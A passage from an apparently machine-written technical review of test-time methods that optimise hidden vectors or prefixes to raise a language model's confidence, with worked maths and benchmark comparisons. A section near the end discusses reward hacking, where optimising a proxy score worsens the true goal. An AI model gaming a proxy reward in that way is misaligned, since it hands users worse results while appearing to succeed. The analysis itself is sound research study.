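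Suppose an adjustable number v affects two positions in an answer. At one position, token A leads token B by a logit gap of 0.4 − v, and at the other, token C leads token D by 1 + v. When v is zero, A has a probability of 0.60 and C has 0.73. Raising v initially increases the entropy at A's position by about 0.10 per unit of v and lowers it at C's position by about 0.20, so a program that minimises total entropy raises v. Once v passes 0.4, B overtakes A, and raising v further makes the model more certain at both positions. By v = 1, the total entropy has fallen from 1.26 to 1.02 and greedy decoding picks B instead of A.

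EM-INF does not face this trade-off because every logit at every position is a separate number, so it can sharpen each position independently. Each of the thousands of entries in a hidden vector affects many logits at once, and a vector below the top layer also affects later positions through attention. The example does not depend on whether A or B is correct, so a method that can replace a wrong token in this way can also replace a right one.

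Kang, Shi and Chen give an exact formula for how an added input vector acts in the first attention layer, leaving aside the encoding of word order. If t is the layer's original output at some position, the new output is

t′ = (1 − α) t + α b

The vector b depends only on the added vector, and α is the share of attention that a position gives to the added vector. With α = 0.1, the new output is nine-tenths the old output and one-tenth b. b is the same for every position, but α varies. Later layers work on the shifted outputs, and Kang, Shi and Chen found that the shift grew with depth.

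### SLOT: fitting the prompt

SLOT adds one vector, δ, to the final hidden state at every position. A token's logit is the inner product of the token's vector, w, and the hidden state, so adding δ changes the logit by w · δ. Each token's logit changes by the same amount throughout the answer, which makes δ a kind of vocabulary bias fitted to one question.

The program fits δ to the prompt alone, before the model writes anything. Starting from zero, it lowers the loss

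L(δ) = −Σ log p(xᵢ₊₁ | x₁ … xᵢ, δ), summing over the prompt's tokens

Differentiating this gives the update for plain gradient descent:

δ → δ + η Σ (w(xᵢ₊₁) − w̄ᵢ)

Here w̄ᵢ is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities at position i. Each step moves δ towards the tokens in the prompt and away from the ones the model predicted instead. Hu and colleagues typically take three AdamW steps with a learning rate of 0.01, so no entry of δ ends up much larger than 0.03. The steps take little compute because the prompt's hidden states don't depend on δ, so the program computes them once and then works only with the output layer.

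On GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, the fitted shift favoured tokens such as "think" and "reasoning". It suppressed the end-of-text token most of all, which tends to make answers longer. Hu and colleagues interpret this as encouraging more thorough reasoning. The end-of-text token may be suppressed for a simpler reason, based on the update equation. The token does not occur partway through a question, so any probability the model gives it there counts as an error, and δ lowers it. The boost to "reasoning" may come partly from the prompts, since Hu and colleagues describe adding a reasoning template to the question.

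SLOT can change the leading token. For example, if two tokens have logits of 3.0 and 2.9, shifts of −0.1 and +0.1 reverse their order. But its score is based on text the model didn't write, so the model can't raise it by becoming more confident in its own answer. This makes SLOT less exposed to the confidence problem than the other methods here, though the score doesn't directly measure whether the answer is right.

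### LatentSeek: moving away from a rejected answer

LatentSeek gives each early token a hidden state of its own to adjust. The model first writes a complete answer, and the program stores the final hidden states for an initial part of it, for example the first 20%. A grading prompt then has the model judge its own answer, which produces a reward R between −1 and 0. Each stored state hₜ moves by a policy gradient:

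hₜ → hₜ + η R ∇ log p(xₜ | hₜ) = hₜ + η R (w(xₜ) − w̄ₜ)

The program decodes the new states into tokens. The model continues from those tokens to a full answer, then grades it again. The cycle stops when the reward passes a threshold or after about ten rounds. Li and colleagues report that it typically takes fewer than three.

Since R is never positive, an update can only push the model away from the tokens it has just written. Suppose the model has just written token A, which had a probability of 0.6, while token B had 0.4. Their vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, and the model rejects the answer outright, so R = −1. With η = 1, A's logit falls by 0.4 and B's rises by 0.4, which makes B the more likely token, with a probability of about 0.60. EM-INF would have raised A's probability. The update pushes on every stored state, including those whose tokens did not contribute to the mistake.

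Each state gets its gradient from its own token alone. Li and colleagues chose to treat the states as independent because, they argue, the optimisation would otherwise concentrate on the first token, on which all the others depend. However, each state still reflects the text that originally came before it. If the fifth token changes, the sixth still comes from a state that the model computed for the old fifth token. Yu and colleagues show a case where LatentSeek's revised text begins to repeat words ("that that") and the answer changes from one wrong number to another. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the output can be incoherent. They adjust only part of the answer, partly because garbled text makes the model's grading less reliable.

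The grade also determines when the search ends. If the model accepts a wrong answer, LatentSeek makes no updates and returns it. If the model rejects several answers before accepting one, LatentSeek has in effect sampled until an answer passed, so some of the benefit could come from this filtering rather than from the direction of the updates.

### GradCuit: a gradient from every later token

GradCuit uses the same kind of loop but inserts its vectors halfway up the network, at layer 14 in a 28-layer model. The vectors sit between the hidden states of the prompt and those of the answer. They start as the model's hidden states for the sentence "Let's think about this problem and solve it step by step." The program then adjusts an offset, initially zero, that is added to these starting values.

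Every token of the answer can attend to these vectors in the remaining layers. The probability of every token is therefore a differentiable function of every vector, and the update for a vector z sums over the whole answer:

z → z + η R Σ ∇ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, z)

LatentSeek gives the state behind token 10 a gradient only from token 10, even if a poor choice there leads to a wrong sum at token 80. In GradCuit, both tokens contribute to the gradient of every inserted vector. GradCuit computes this gradient by feeding the finished answer back through the model, which processes all the positions in parallel, and then backpropagating through the upper layers.

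To compute the reward, the model judges the final answer as correct (R = 0) or incorrect (R = −1), given the question but not the reasoning. The loop ends as soon as R reaches 0, so every update happens with R = −1 and is designed only to make the rejected answer less probable. The objective does not indicate which other answer would be better. Yu and colleagues add no penalty for drifting from the original model, but the program makes at most ten updates, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, so each entry moves by roughly 0.01 at most. Across their main experiments, the model wrote an average of 2.4 answers per problem, including the first.

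Yu and colleagues also measured which answer tokens had the largest gradients with respect to the vectors. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, these were connecting words such as "because", "therefore" and "then", and they conclude that the vectors mainly influence how the model moves from one step to the next. Part of the pattern could simply reflect how certain the model is of each token. The gradient of a token's log-probability shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain of that token, and there are more plausible ways to begin the next step than to finish a multiplication.

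### Test-Time Steering Vectors: entropy as the loss

Kang, Shi and Chen put 20 adjustable vectors in front of the prompt and use the same score as EM-INF. The model writes answers with the vectors in place, and the program lowers the average entropy over all n generated tokens:

V → V − η ∇ (1/n) Σ Hₜ

The gradient passes through every layer of the frozen model to reach V. The paper's list of contributions describes the method as needing no access to internal gradients, which seems to contradict this step. Backpropagation on text the model has already written gives only one of the two terms that Huang and colleagues derived for the entropy of a whole answer. It omits the other term, which is the effect of a new V on which text the model writes next.

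Optimising a prefix has nearly the same objective as EM-INF but can reach many more outcomes. For example, 90/10 and 10/90 splits between A and B both have an entropy of 0.33. Starting from a 60/40 split, EM-INF can reach only the one that favours A, while a prefix can reach either, depending on how the network responds to the vectors and on what happens at the other positions.

The main version of the method fits one prefix to an entire set of test questions, without their answers, over 20 passes, then uses that prefix for every question. This is closer to light training than to optimising for a single question. Kang, Shi and Chen also tested a separate prefix for each question on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. This raised the MATH-500 score by 4 points, compared with 29 for the shared prefix.

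### LTPO: placeholders and noise

LTPO inserts K placeholder tokens after the question. These are reserved tokens with no ordinary meaning, and their input vectors, H, are the quantities to optimise. The procedure is:

1. Draw random noise ε from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, separately for every entry of every vector, and add it to H.
2. Run the frozen model once on the prompt and the perturbed vectors. Read the next-token probabilities at the K placeholder positions.
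3. Compute the top-k confidence at each position. The average is the reward R.
4. Move the vectors: H → H + η R ε / σ².
5. Shrink σ, usually by 5% or 10%, and repeat, for up to 20 steps.
6. Take the vectors with the highest reward from any step, and let the model write its answer by greedy decoding.

The loop is fast because the model writes nothing until the last step. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the AIME 2024 competition, 20 steps took 1.86 of the roughly 32 seconds spent on each problem. LatentSeek, which writes a full answer in every round, took around 900 to 1,000 seconds in the same comparison.

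Later tokens attend to the placeholders, so even an arbitrary vector there can change the whole answer. Ye and colleagues report that average answer length on the AIME problems fell from 2,886 tokens to 1,420 with LTPO, and suggest that the vectors hold reasoning the model would otherwise write out. But LTPO uses a prompt for brief calculations, while the comparison uses one for step-by-step reasoning, so some of the reduction could come from the wording.

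### What LTPO's reward measures

The reward is computed before the model generates any answer. At most placeholder positions, the next token is another placeholder. The paper's equations put the vectors at the end of the input, so only the last vector's distribution concerns the answer, and it covers only the answer's first token. With eight vectors, that distribution makes up one-eighth of the reward. The rest measures how sharply the model predicts a continuation after a string of meaningless tokens that the program has perturbed.

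Ye and colleagues argue that well-formed reasoning should make the model more confident in what follows. That may be true, but most of the evidence comes from written reasoning, not from the distribution after a random vector. LTPO also computes its reward at a different position from where the model writes its answer, so a higher reward doesn't restrict which tokens are most likely in the answer.

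As with any top-k score, a high reward can mean either confidence or high uncertainty. With k = 10, a reward of 5 fits a distribution in which one token has a probability of 0.965 and the next nine have 0.0039 each. It also fits one in which the ten most likely tokens have 0.0067 each and the remaining 93% of the probability is spread over the rest of the vocabulary. Large random perturbations could produce either kind of distribution, and Ye and colleagues don't report how much probability the top ten tokens held.

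### A gradient estimated from noise

The update in step 4 is a policy gradient, in the form known as REINFORCE. To see why it works on average, take a single entry and suppose that the reward near its current value is R₀ + gε, where g is the slope. Then

R ε / σ² = R₀ ε / σ² + g ε² / σ²

Over many draws, the first term averages to zero, because ε is negative as often as it is positive. The second averages to g, the slope the program is meant to estimate. But LTPO makes only one draw before each update, so the first term doesn't cancel. The reward is always positive, so every update moves the vectors towards the noise just tried, even if that noise lowered the score. A good draw only produces a somewhat longer step than a bad one. If the average reward is 5 and a draw changes it by 0.5, about a tenth of the step depends on how the draw changed the reward.

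A standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from each draw's reward, such as the average reward of several draws, so that the update moves away from below-average draws. An unsigned online commentary on the LTPO paper recommends this and describes the existing method as "really just random search that just happens to use the REINFORCE estimator".

The estimate is even weaker because there are so many dimensions. Ten vectors in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model have about 41,000 entries in total. Twenty random directions in a space that large capture, on average, about 0.05% of the squared length of any fixed gradient.

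The reward is differentiable with respect to the vectors almost everywhere, although Ye and colleagues say they use this estimate because the reward is not differentiable. The model's layers, the softmax, the logarithm and the average all have derivatives, and the top-k step lacks one only where two tokens tie for the last place in the top k. The score is continuous even at those points. Policy gradients are necessary when a score depends on sampled text, as in LatentSeek, but LTPO's loop samples no text. One forward and one backward pass would give the exact gradient, but would use more memory.

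### The size of an LTPO step

The published settings show how little the updates move the vectors. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, the noise σ starts at 10 and the learning rate η is 0.01. The paper's worked example, from MATH-500, has rewards of 4.8 and 6.4, so 5 is a reasonable round figure. For a typical noise value of 10, one update moves an entry by

η R ε / σ² = 0.01 × 5 × 10 / 100 = 0.005

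The noise is thus about 2,000 times larger than the step. The next table repeats the calculation for other published settings, again with a reward of 5.

| Model and benchmark | Initial noise σ | Learning rate η | Typical move per entry | Noise divided by move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, AIME 2024 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 80 |
| Llama 8B, fixed settings for all benchmarks | 5 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1,000 |
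| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 10 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 2,000 |
| Llama 8B, MATH-500 | 5 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 10,000 |
| Llama 3B, MATH-500 | 20 | 0.0001 | 0.000025 | 800,000 |

Each move is proportional to 1/σ, so the moves grow as the noise shrinks. In the GSM8K setting, σ falls by 10% at each step, so by the twentieth step the noise is about 1.35 and the move is about 0.037. The moves point in unrelated random directions and partly cancel, so together they displace a typical entry by about 0.08.

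Twenty steps of this size, in mostly random directions, also seem unlikely to tune individual vectors as precisely as Ye and colleagues' explanation of the method requires. They found that accuracy stayed steady when they varied the number of placeholders from 1 to 16, and suggested that the optimisation uses the useful vectors and refines the surplus ones until they do no harm.

### Which vectors LTPO keeps

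Step 6 matters because, as Ye and colleagues found, the vectors with the highest reward gave better accuracy than those from the last step. They don't state whether the retained vectors include the noise. The program computes each reward on the perturbed vectors, H + ε, so "the vectors that achieved the highest reward" should, read literally, be the perturbed ones, though this is an inference from the wording and the equations.

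If the noise is included, the vectors that go into the final answer consist of the original placeholder, an accumulated displacement of at most about 0.08, and noise of between 1.35 and 10. Even at the last step, the displacement is only about 6% of the noise. In that case, LTPO does nearly the same thing as the much simpler procedure of drawing 20 random perturbations of decreasing size, measuring the confidence of each, and keeping the one with the highest confidence. The policy gradient would contribute very little, so setting the learning rate to zero should barely change the results. Ye and colleagues compare LTPO with unoptimised placeholders, but report no run that keeps the noise and the selection without the updates.

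If the noise is not included in the vectors the model uses, the program would choose those vectors by a reward measured on different ones, which are about 1.35 to 10 away in a typical entry, depending on the step. The chosen vectors would differ from the untouched placeholders by less than 0.1 per entry. That difference could still affect the answer if the placeholders have very small entries, as token embeddings often do, but selection by reward would contribute little to the effect.

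On the more literal reading, LTPO belongs with the methods that select by confidence, such as best-of-N, except that it selects among perturbed inputs rather than finished answers. Selection limits how far it can raise the score. If the rewards of random perturbations follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 only about 3.2. Backpropagation on the same reward doesn't have this limit and could raise the confidence far beyond what random draws would find, which would amplify both the useful signal in the score and its errors.

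## Theory: when raising confidence raises correctness

The case for using confidence as an objective depends on two premises. The first is that a capable model is right more often when it is confident. The second is that this link still holds under optimisation, so that raising the model's confidence in an answer also makes the answer more likely to be right. The correlations described earlier are evidence only about the first premise.

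The link between confidence and correctness also has to hold within a single question. A model may be confident and right on easy problems but unsure and wrong on hard ones, which produces a strong correlation across a benchmark. But a test-time method can only move probability among the possible answers to the question it is given, so the right answer to that question has to score higher on confidence than the wrong ones.

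*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) gives an optimistic account of why raising a model's confidence might raise correctness. It defines sharpening as any process that tilts a model towards responses it is more certain of. The idea is that models have "hidden knowledge", meaning that the best responses already score well by the model's own measure but are hard to find among so many possible texts. Greedy decoding and low-temperature sampling are rough attempts at that search, made one token at a time. A better optimiser would then find answers that the model scores highly but rarely produces. The paper treats whether sharpening helps as an empirical question, since nothing guarantees in advance that a model's certainty relates to how well it does a task.

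### When falling entropy tracks correctness

Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, set out what would have to be true for entropy to track correctness. They look at two effects of each new step in a model's reasoning. The step lowers the entropy of the model's distribution over final answers by

δ = H(answer | reasoning before the step) − H(answer | reasoning including the step)

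and it changes the log-probability of the right answer by

Δ = log [P(right answer | reasoning including the step) / P(right answer | reasoning before the step)]

Their assumption is that, among the steps that lower entropy, the average Δ is positive. Individual steps can still mislead.

They prove that falling entropy doesn't by itself guarantee that the right answer becomes more likely. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and the only wrong answer has 0.6. Moving the right answer's probability to either 0.2 or 0.8 lowers the entropy from 0.67 to 0.50 nats.

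The rules of probability add a further constraint. The model's current probability for an answer averages over every step it might write next, so if that probability is 0.4 now, it must also be 0.4 on average after the next step. In the example, the step up to 0.8 can therefore happen only one time in three, and the average Δ is −0.23. The assumption can hold only if some steps raise the entropy and those steps tend to make the right answer less likely. For example, the right answer's probability might start at 0.6, rise to 0.9 one time in four, and otherwise fall to 0.5. Every step that lowers entropy then makes the right answer more likely.

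Testing the assumption at every step would have taken too much computation, so Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested it at checkpoints along one reasoning trace per question. At each checkpoint they sampled 16 continuations to estimate the distribution over final answers. They measured the correlation, along each trace, between the entropy of that distribution and the negative log-probability of the right answer. A positive correlation means the model tends to give the right answer more probability as it becomes more certain. The table gives some of the average correlations for GSM8K and for MATH, a set of competition problems.

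| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, instruction-tuned | MATH, base | MATH, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.30 | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.36 | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

In the Gemma and Llama base models, which have learned only to predict text, the probability of the right answer fell as certainty grew, even on school arithmetic. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data: raw text rewards any predictable continuation, while worked solutions tie the reasoning to a correct answer. When they fine-tuned the base version of Gemma-2-2B on GSM8K solutions, the correlation between certainty and correctness rose from negative to positive. *Think Just Enough* (2025) proposes that advanced reinforcement learning creates the entropy thresholds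 that separate right from wrong reasoning. The Gemma experiment suggests that supervised fine-tuning can be enough, at least for easy problems. The Qwen base model had a strong positive correlation without either kind of training.

The correlation was weaker on MATH, and almost zero for the smallest model in the table. This is a concern for test-time optimisation, because hard problems leave the most room for improvement.

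When Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues shuffled the tokens of the reasoning before measuring the entropy, the average correlation across four models fell from between 0.52 and 0.80 to between −0.13 and 0.02. The link therefore depends on orderly reasoning, and it may not survive optimisation, because a vector that an optimiser has changed is no longer text. The entropy they measured was also that of the final answer, whereas EM-INF and LTPO score the distribution over the next token. They leave open whether deliberately changing a model's entropy can improve its reasoning.

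### A small step along the confidence gradient

To analyse the optimisation, Ye and colleagues define an expected confidence, J_conf(H), and an expected correctness, J_corr(H), for each setting H of LTPO's vectors. Both are averages over the random noise the method adds to the vectors. The program can estimate the confidence, but it can't compute the correctness without the answer to the problem.

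Their first theorem concerns one very small step of gradient ascent on confidence. The step changes the expected correctness by approximately

ΔJ_corr ≈ η (∇J_conf · ∇J_corr)

Since the learning rate η is positive, correctness rises if and only if the dot product is positive, which means that the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart. At 80 degrees, a step still gains about 17% of what it would gain by following the correctness gradient directly, while at 100 degrees it loses the same amount.

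The result holds only for very small steps, because both gradients change as the vectors move. Suppose that moving a distance x in the direction of rising confidence gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 + 0.2x − 0.1x². The two gradients agree at the start, and correctness rises to 0.6 at x = 1. It then falls to 0.5 at x = 2 and 0.2 at x = 3, even if confidence keeps rising. The program measures only confidence, so it has no basis for stopping at x = 1.

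The theorem also assumes the exact gradient. LTPO's steps mostly follow the random noise of the latest draw, so a single step has roughly a 50% chance of raising correctness, even where the two gradients align.

### Basins around confident wrong answers

The second theorem describes what Ye and colleagues call the "confidently incorrect" trap. A trap is a setting of the vectors where confidence is higher than at any nearby setting, but the chance of a correct answer is below some small number ε. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a continuous uphill path in confidence leads to the trap. Any start inside the basin ends at the trap, with expected correctness below ε. The proof uses the fact that confidence changes along the path at a rate of

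dJ_conf/dt = |∇J_conf|²

which is never negative. Confidence can't fall, so a path that has come close enough to the peak can't leave it again.

Much of this is true by definition, since the basin is the set of points that lead to the trap. The proof adds that a peak attracts the points around it, so the basin is more than a single point. The argument doesn't depend on whether the answer at the peak is correct. The same proof, with "below ε" changed to "above 1 − ε", shows that optimisation starting near a confident right answer ends at the right answer. Traps are therefore possible, but the theorem gives no reason to think they are more common than peaks at right answers.

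An actual LTPO run also differs from a continuous uphill path, so it can escape a trap or jump into one. It takes between 5 and 20 steps with a fixed learning rate, while the theorem describes where a path ends up after unlimited time. The noise usually shrinks at each step, and because J_conf is an average over the noise, J_conf changes during the run. Heavy noise can average away a narrow peak. LTPO then keeps the highest-scoring vectors from any step, which may lie outside the basin where the run began.

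Neither theorem establishes how common traps are, how large their basins are, or how a program could detect one without access to the correct answer. Confidence is high and the gradient is zero at both right and wrong peaks. The closest evidence on frequency comes from majority votes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions on which the most common answer is wrong rises sharply with difficulty. Wrong majorities show how often a model favours a wrong answer, though they aren't the same as basins in vector space.

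Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* why a wrong majority is so hard to detect. They separate voting errors caused by too few samples from those that occur because the model's most likely answer is wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time. A single sample is wrong 60% of the time, a vote among 11 samples is wrong about 75% of the time, and a vote among 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. More samples only make the vote more likely to pick the model's most likely answer. Without outside supervision, there is generally no way to tell that this answer is wrong, because a decisive wrong majority looks just as reliable as a decisive right one.

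### The sharpening theorem

He and colleagues prove what happens when a model trains repeatedly on its own majority vote. In each round the model answers a question many times. Answers that match the most common one earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. The training objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the model as it stood at the start of the round. The ideal solution multiplies the probability of every text that gives the majority answer by e^(1/β) and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. If the majority answer has probability p, the round changes it as follows:

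p → p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose that the most common answer is wrong and has a probability of 40%, the right answer has 35%, and β is 1.

| Round | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e, or about 2.72. The right answer's probability started only five points behind, but it shrinks in the same proportion as the probabilities of the worst guesses.

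By the theorem, the majority answer's probability converges to 1 if the same answer wins every vote and every update makes real progress. If each round reaches its ideal solution, the probability left for other answers is eventually multiplied by about e^(−1/β) per round, which is 0.37 here. Actual training takes one gradient step per round, which moves only partway to that solution, so the percentages in the table are upper limits on the pace. A larger β also slows convergence but doesn't change the end point. At β = 10, each round multiplies the majority answer's odds by only 1.1.

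The drift accumulates to that end point because each round penalises divergence from the latest model. If every round penalised divergence from the original model instead, the ideal solution would stay at 64% however many rounds followed.

The assumption of a stable majority is weakest when two answers are nearly tied. He and colleagues normally sample eight answers per question. With the starting probabilities above, the right answer would outnumber the wrong one in about 36% of these sets of eight. If it won the first vote, an ideal update would raise its probability to 59%, and later rounds would probably favour it too. Chance in an early vote can therefore decide which of two close answers the model becomes certain of.

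### What carries over to a frozen model

The theorem concerns weight updates with majority voting, so it doesn't apply directly to a frozen model. EM-INF is the closest to the process the theorem describes, because its repeated steps also raise the probability of whichever token is already most likely. But the sharpening stops at a threshold and doesn't carry over to the next position or question.

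He and colleagues sketch an extension to other confidence rewards. The argument requires a reward that is higher for more probable texts, such as the sequence log-probability. They note that self-certainty fails this condition, because the next-token distributions can be sharply peaked even along a very improbable text. LTPO's top-k score is the same kind of average over fewer tokens, so the sketch doesn't cover it either.

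The proof also relies on the initially most probable answer staying the most probable. This holds under the ideal update, but optimising hidden vectors can make a different answer the most probable. The sharpening theorem therefore doesn't predict whether LTPO will keep or change the model's initial top answer.

The ideal distribution in ∇-Reasoner has the same exponential form, but Wang and colleagues use the frozen model as a fixed reference. The original probabilities therefore still affect the result however long the optimisation runs, much as in the version of the example that stays at 64%.

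### How far selection and gradients can move a model

Choosing the best of N samples has a built-in limit. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the KL divergence between the selected output and the model's ordinary output is at most

ln N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16, the formula gives 1.835 nats (the unit of divergence when using natural logarithms). The true divergence can be much lower, although earlier papers treated the formula as exact. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, however large N is.

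Selecting one of 16 samples can raise an output's probability at most sixteenfold, because the output has to appear among the samples before a program can select it. An absurd answer with a probability of 1 in 100,000 therefore stays below 1 in 6,000, no matter how well it scores.

Moving a continuous vector has no such built-in limit. If the network responds strongly enough, gradient ascent could make that absurd answer nearly certain. Moving all the probability onto an output that originally had probability p produces a divergence of −ln p, which is 11.5 nats here. The limit has to come from a penalty on divergence, a threshold, or a cap on the number and size of the steps.

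LTPO falls somewhere between the two. If it mainly selects the best of 20 random perturbations, the formula gives a limit of 2.05 nats. But this limit would apply to the distance from the model's output under a typical random perturbation, and the noise may already have moved that output far from the original.

A large divergence isn't necessarily harmful, because the direction of the change matters as well as its size. For example, if greedy decoding always produces a particular thousand-token answer, and each token has a probability of 0.95 under ordinary sampling, the divergence between the two methods is about 51 nats, yet greedy decoding is routine.

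### Over-optimised proxies and the case for small steps

A proxy chosen because it works in familiar conditions may fail when optimisation creates unfamiliar ones. To make this precise, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a score that correlates with the true goal under some base policy, meaning an ordinary way of behaving. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy makes the true result worse than it was under the base policy.

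They also prove a lower bound on the true improvement. For a system that gives one answer to a question, it takes the form

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²)

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the original model, and r is the correlation between the proxy and the true goal. The χ² divergence is another measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the original, and it grows quickly when a few outputs become many times more likely. The next table applies the bound to best-of-N selection with r = 0.6 and a normally distributed proxy.

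| N | Limit on KL divergence (nats) | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.42 | None |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | None |

The guarantee stops holding somewhere between four and eight samples, but selection doesn't necessarily become harmful there. If the proxy and the true goal had a joint normal distribution, the true gain would still be 0.6 times the proxy gain at N = 16. The bound covers the worst case that the same correlation allows, in which the highest proxy scores belong to bad answers. Both cases are consistent with a correlation of 0.6, so knowing the correlation isn't enough to tell which one applies to a method.

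Experiments with learned reward models show that the decline happens in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compares a proxy reward model with a "gold" one that stands in for the true goal, and finds that the gold score peaks and then falls as the model diverges from the original. Reinforcement learning needs more divergence than best-of-N both to improve the score and to over-optimise it, so a divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. A KL penalty can limit how far a model moves, but in this study it did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence.

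*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Past a certain divergence, true performance can level off or fall. The proxies' accuracy depends on how much preference data they were trained on. Confidence can't be improved with more training data at test time, because the model is frozen and how well its confidence tracks correctness is therefore fixed.

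A few small steps of test-time optimisation may stay in the region where raising confidence still raises correctness. The first two rows of the table support this, as does the earlier example in which correctness rises until x = 1. But the steps must have a small effect on the output, and even a slight shift in a hidden vector can change the whole answer. In LTPO, the noise is also far larger than the updates.

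Small steps also help only if raising confidence raises correctness at the starting point for that question. When a wrong answer leads by 40% to 35%, even the smallest sharpening step favours the wrong answer, so keeping the steps small only limits the damage.

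## Benchmark experiments and their controls

Raising confidence helps only if the right answer already tends to be more probable than the others when the optimisation starts, and we can't work out from theory how often that happens. Benchmarks give more direct evidence, because researchers can run the same model on the same problems with and without the method and count the correct answers. The papers that introduce these methods all report gains. But each method also changes something else, such as the prompt, the number of attempts or the randomness of the sampling, and any of these can raise accuracy by itself. A useful control therefore makes the same additional changes without the optimisation.

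GSM8K has 1,319 test problems and MATH-500 has 500, but each year's AIME has only 30, so a single AIME problem changes the accuracy score by 3.33 percentage points.

### One model on one benchmark

Five of the methods have results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each method and for the closest control in the same paper.

| Method | Ordinary decoding | With the method | Closest control |
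|---|---|---|---|
| EM-INF | 40.6 | 43.0 | 43.6 (adaptive temperature) |
| ∇-Reasoner | 40.6 | 55.8 | 52.2 (best-of-8 sampling) |
| LatentSeek | 47.6 | 54.6 | 51.2 (best-of-N sampling) |
| LTPO, tuned | 48.6 | 49.0 | 46.2 (unoptimised placeholders) |
| GradCuit | 50.6 | 57.4 | 54.2 (random update directions) |

The baseline scores range from 40.6% to 50.6%. The papers use different prompts and length limits. For example, Wang and colleagues stop answers at 1,024 tokens and Ye and colleagues at 4,096. GradCuit's baseline score is higher than LTPO's score after optimisation, but this is not evidence about either method, because only scores within a row can be meaningfully compared.

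Every method beats ordinary decoding, but the controls show much of the same improvement, and EM-INF's control shows all of it. LTPO is unusual because its control scores below ordinary decoding. On this benchmark, adding the placeholders and their prompt lowers the score by 2.4 points, and the optimisation then raises it by 2.8.

For Test-Time Steering Vectors, the relevant result on MATH-500 is the 4-point gain from separate prefixes, not the 29-point gain from the shared prefix. A prefix used for every question can hold little detail about any one of them, so such a large gain probably reflects a general change in how the model writes its answers.

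### Whether something simpler does as well

Agarwal and colleagues tested EM-INF on five mathematics benchmarks. The table shows the average accuracy for three models. The vote is a majority vote among four sampled answers.

| Model | Sampling at T = 0.1 | Greedy decoding | Vote among 4 | Adaptive temperature | EM-INF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 44.2 | 45.1 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 46.4 |
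| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.8 | 40.3 | 43.3 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.6 | 19.6 | 21.1 | 23.1 | 21.7 |

EM-INF beats greedy decoding by 1.2 to 2.1 points. Adaptive temperature, which lowers entropy without any gradient steps, beats EM-INF for two of the three models. On UGPhysics, an undergraduate physics benchmark, EM-INF beats greedy decoding by 3.2 to 4.3 points, and adaptive temperature again comes within about a point of EM-INF. The benefit therefore seems to come from lower entropy in general, with the gradient method adding little.

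That explanation is also incomplete, because greedy decoding does worse than EM-INF. EM-INF moves every distribution towards the greedy choice, so if certainty were the whole benefit, greedy decoding should do at least as well. Perhaps a moderate amount of randomness works better than either a lot or none, for instance because it stops the model from repeating itself. Ordinary sampling at a fixed temperature of about 0.5 would test this, but the main results include only temperatures of 0.1 and zero. Chance may also explain some of the difference. The Qwen mathematics model's biggest gain over greedy decoding is on AIME, from 11.1% to 14.4%. The AIME scores are all multiples of one ninetieth, which suggests that there were 90 problems and that EM-INF solved three more.

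The most striking claim for EM-INF concerns SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark. With EM-INF, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 10.7% of the main problems, compared with 4.6% under greedy decoding and 9.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. These percentages fit a test set of 65 problems, on which the scores would be seven, three and six. On the subproblems that make up each main problem, EM-INF scored 27.1%, below both adaptive temperature at 28.8% and GPT-4o at 35.4%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, EM-INF did best on the subproblems but solved one main problem, compared with two for greedy decoding.

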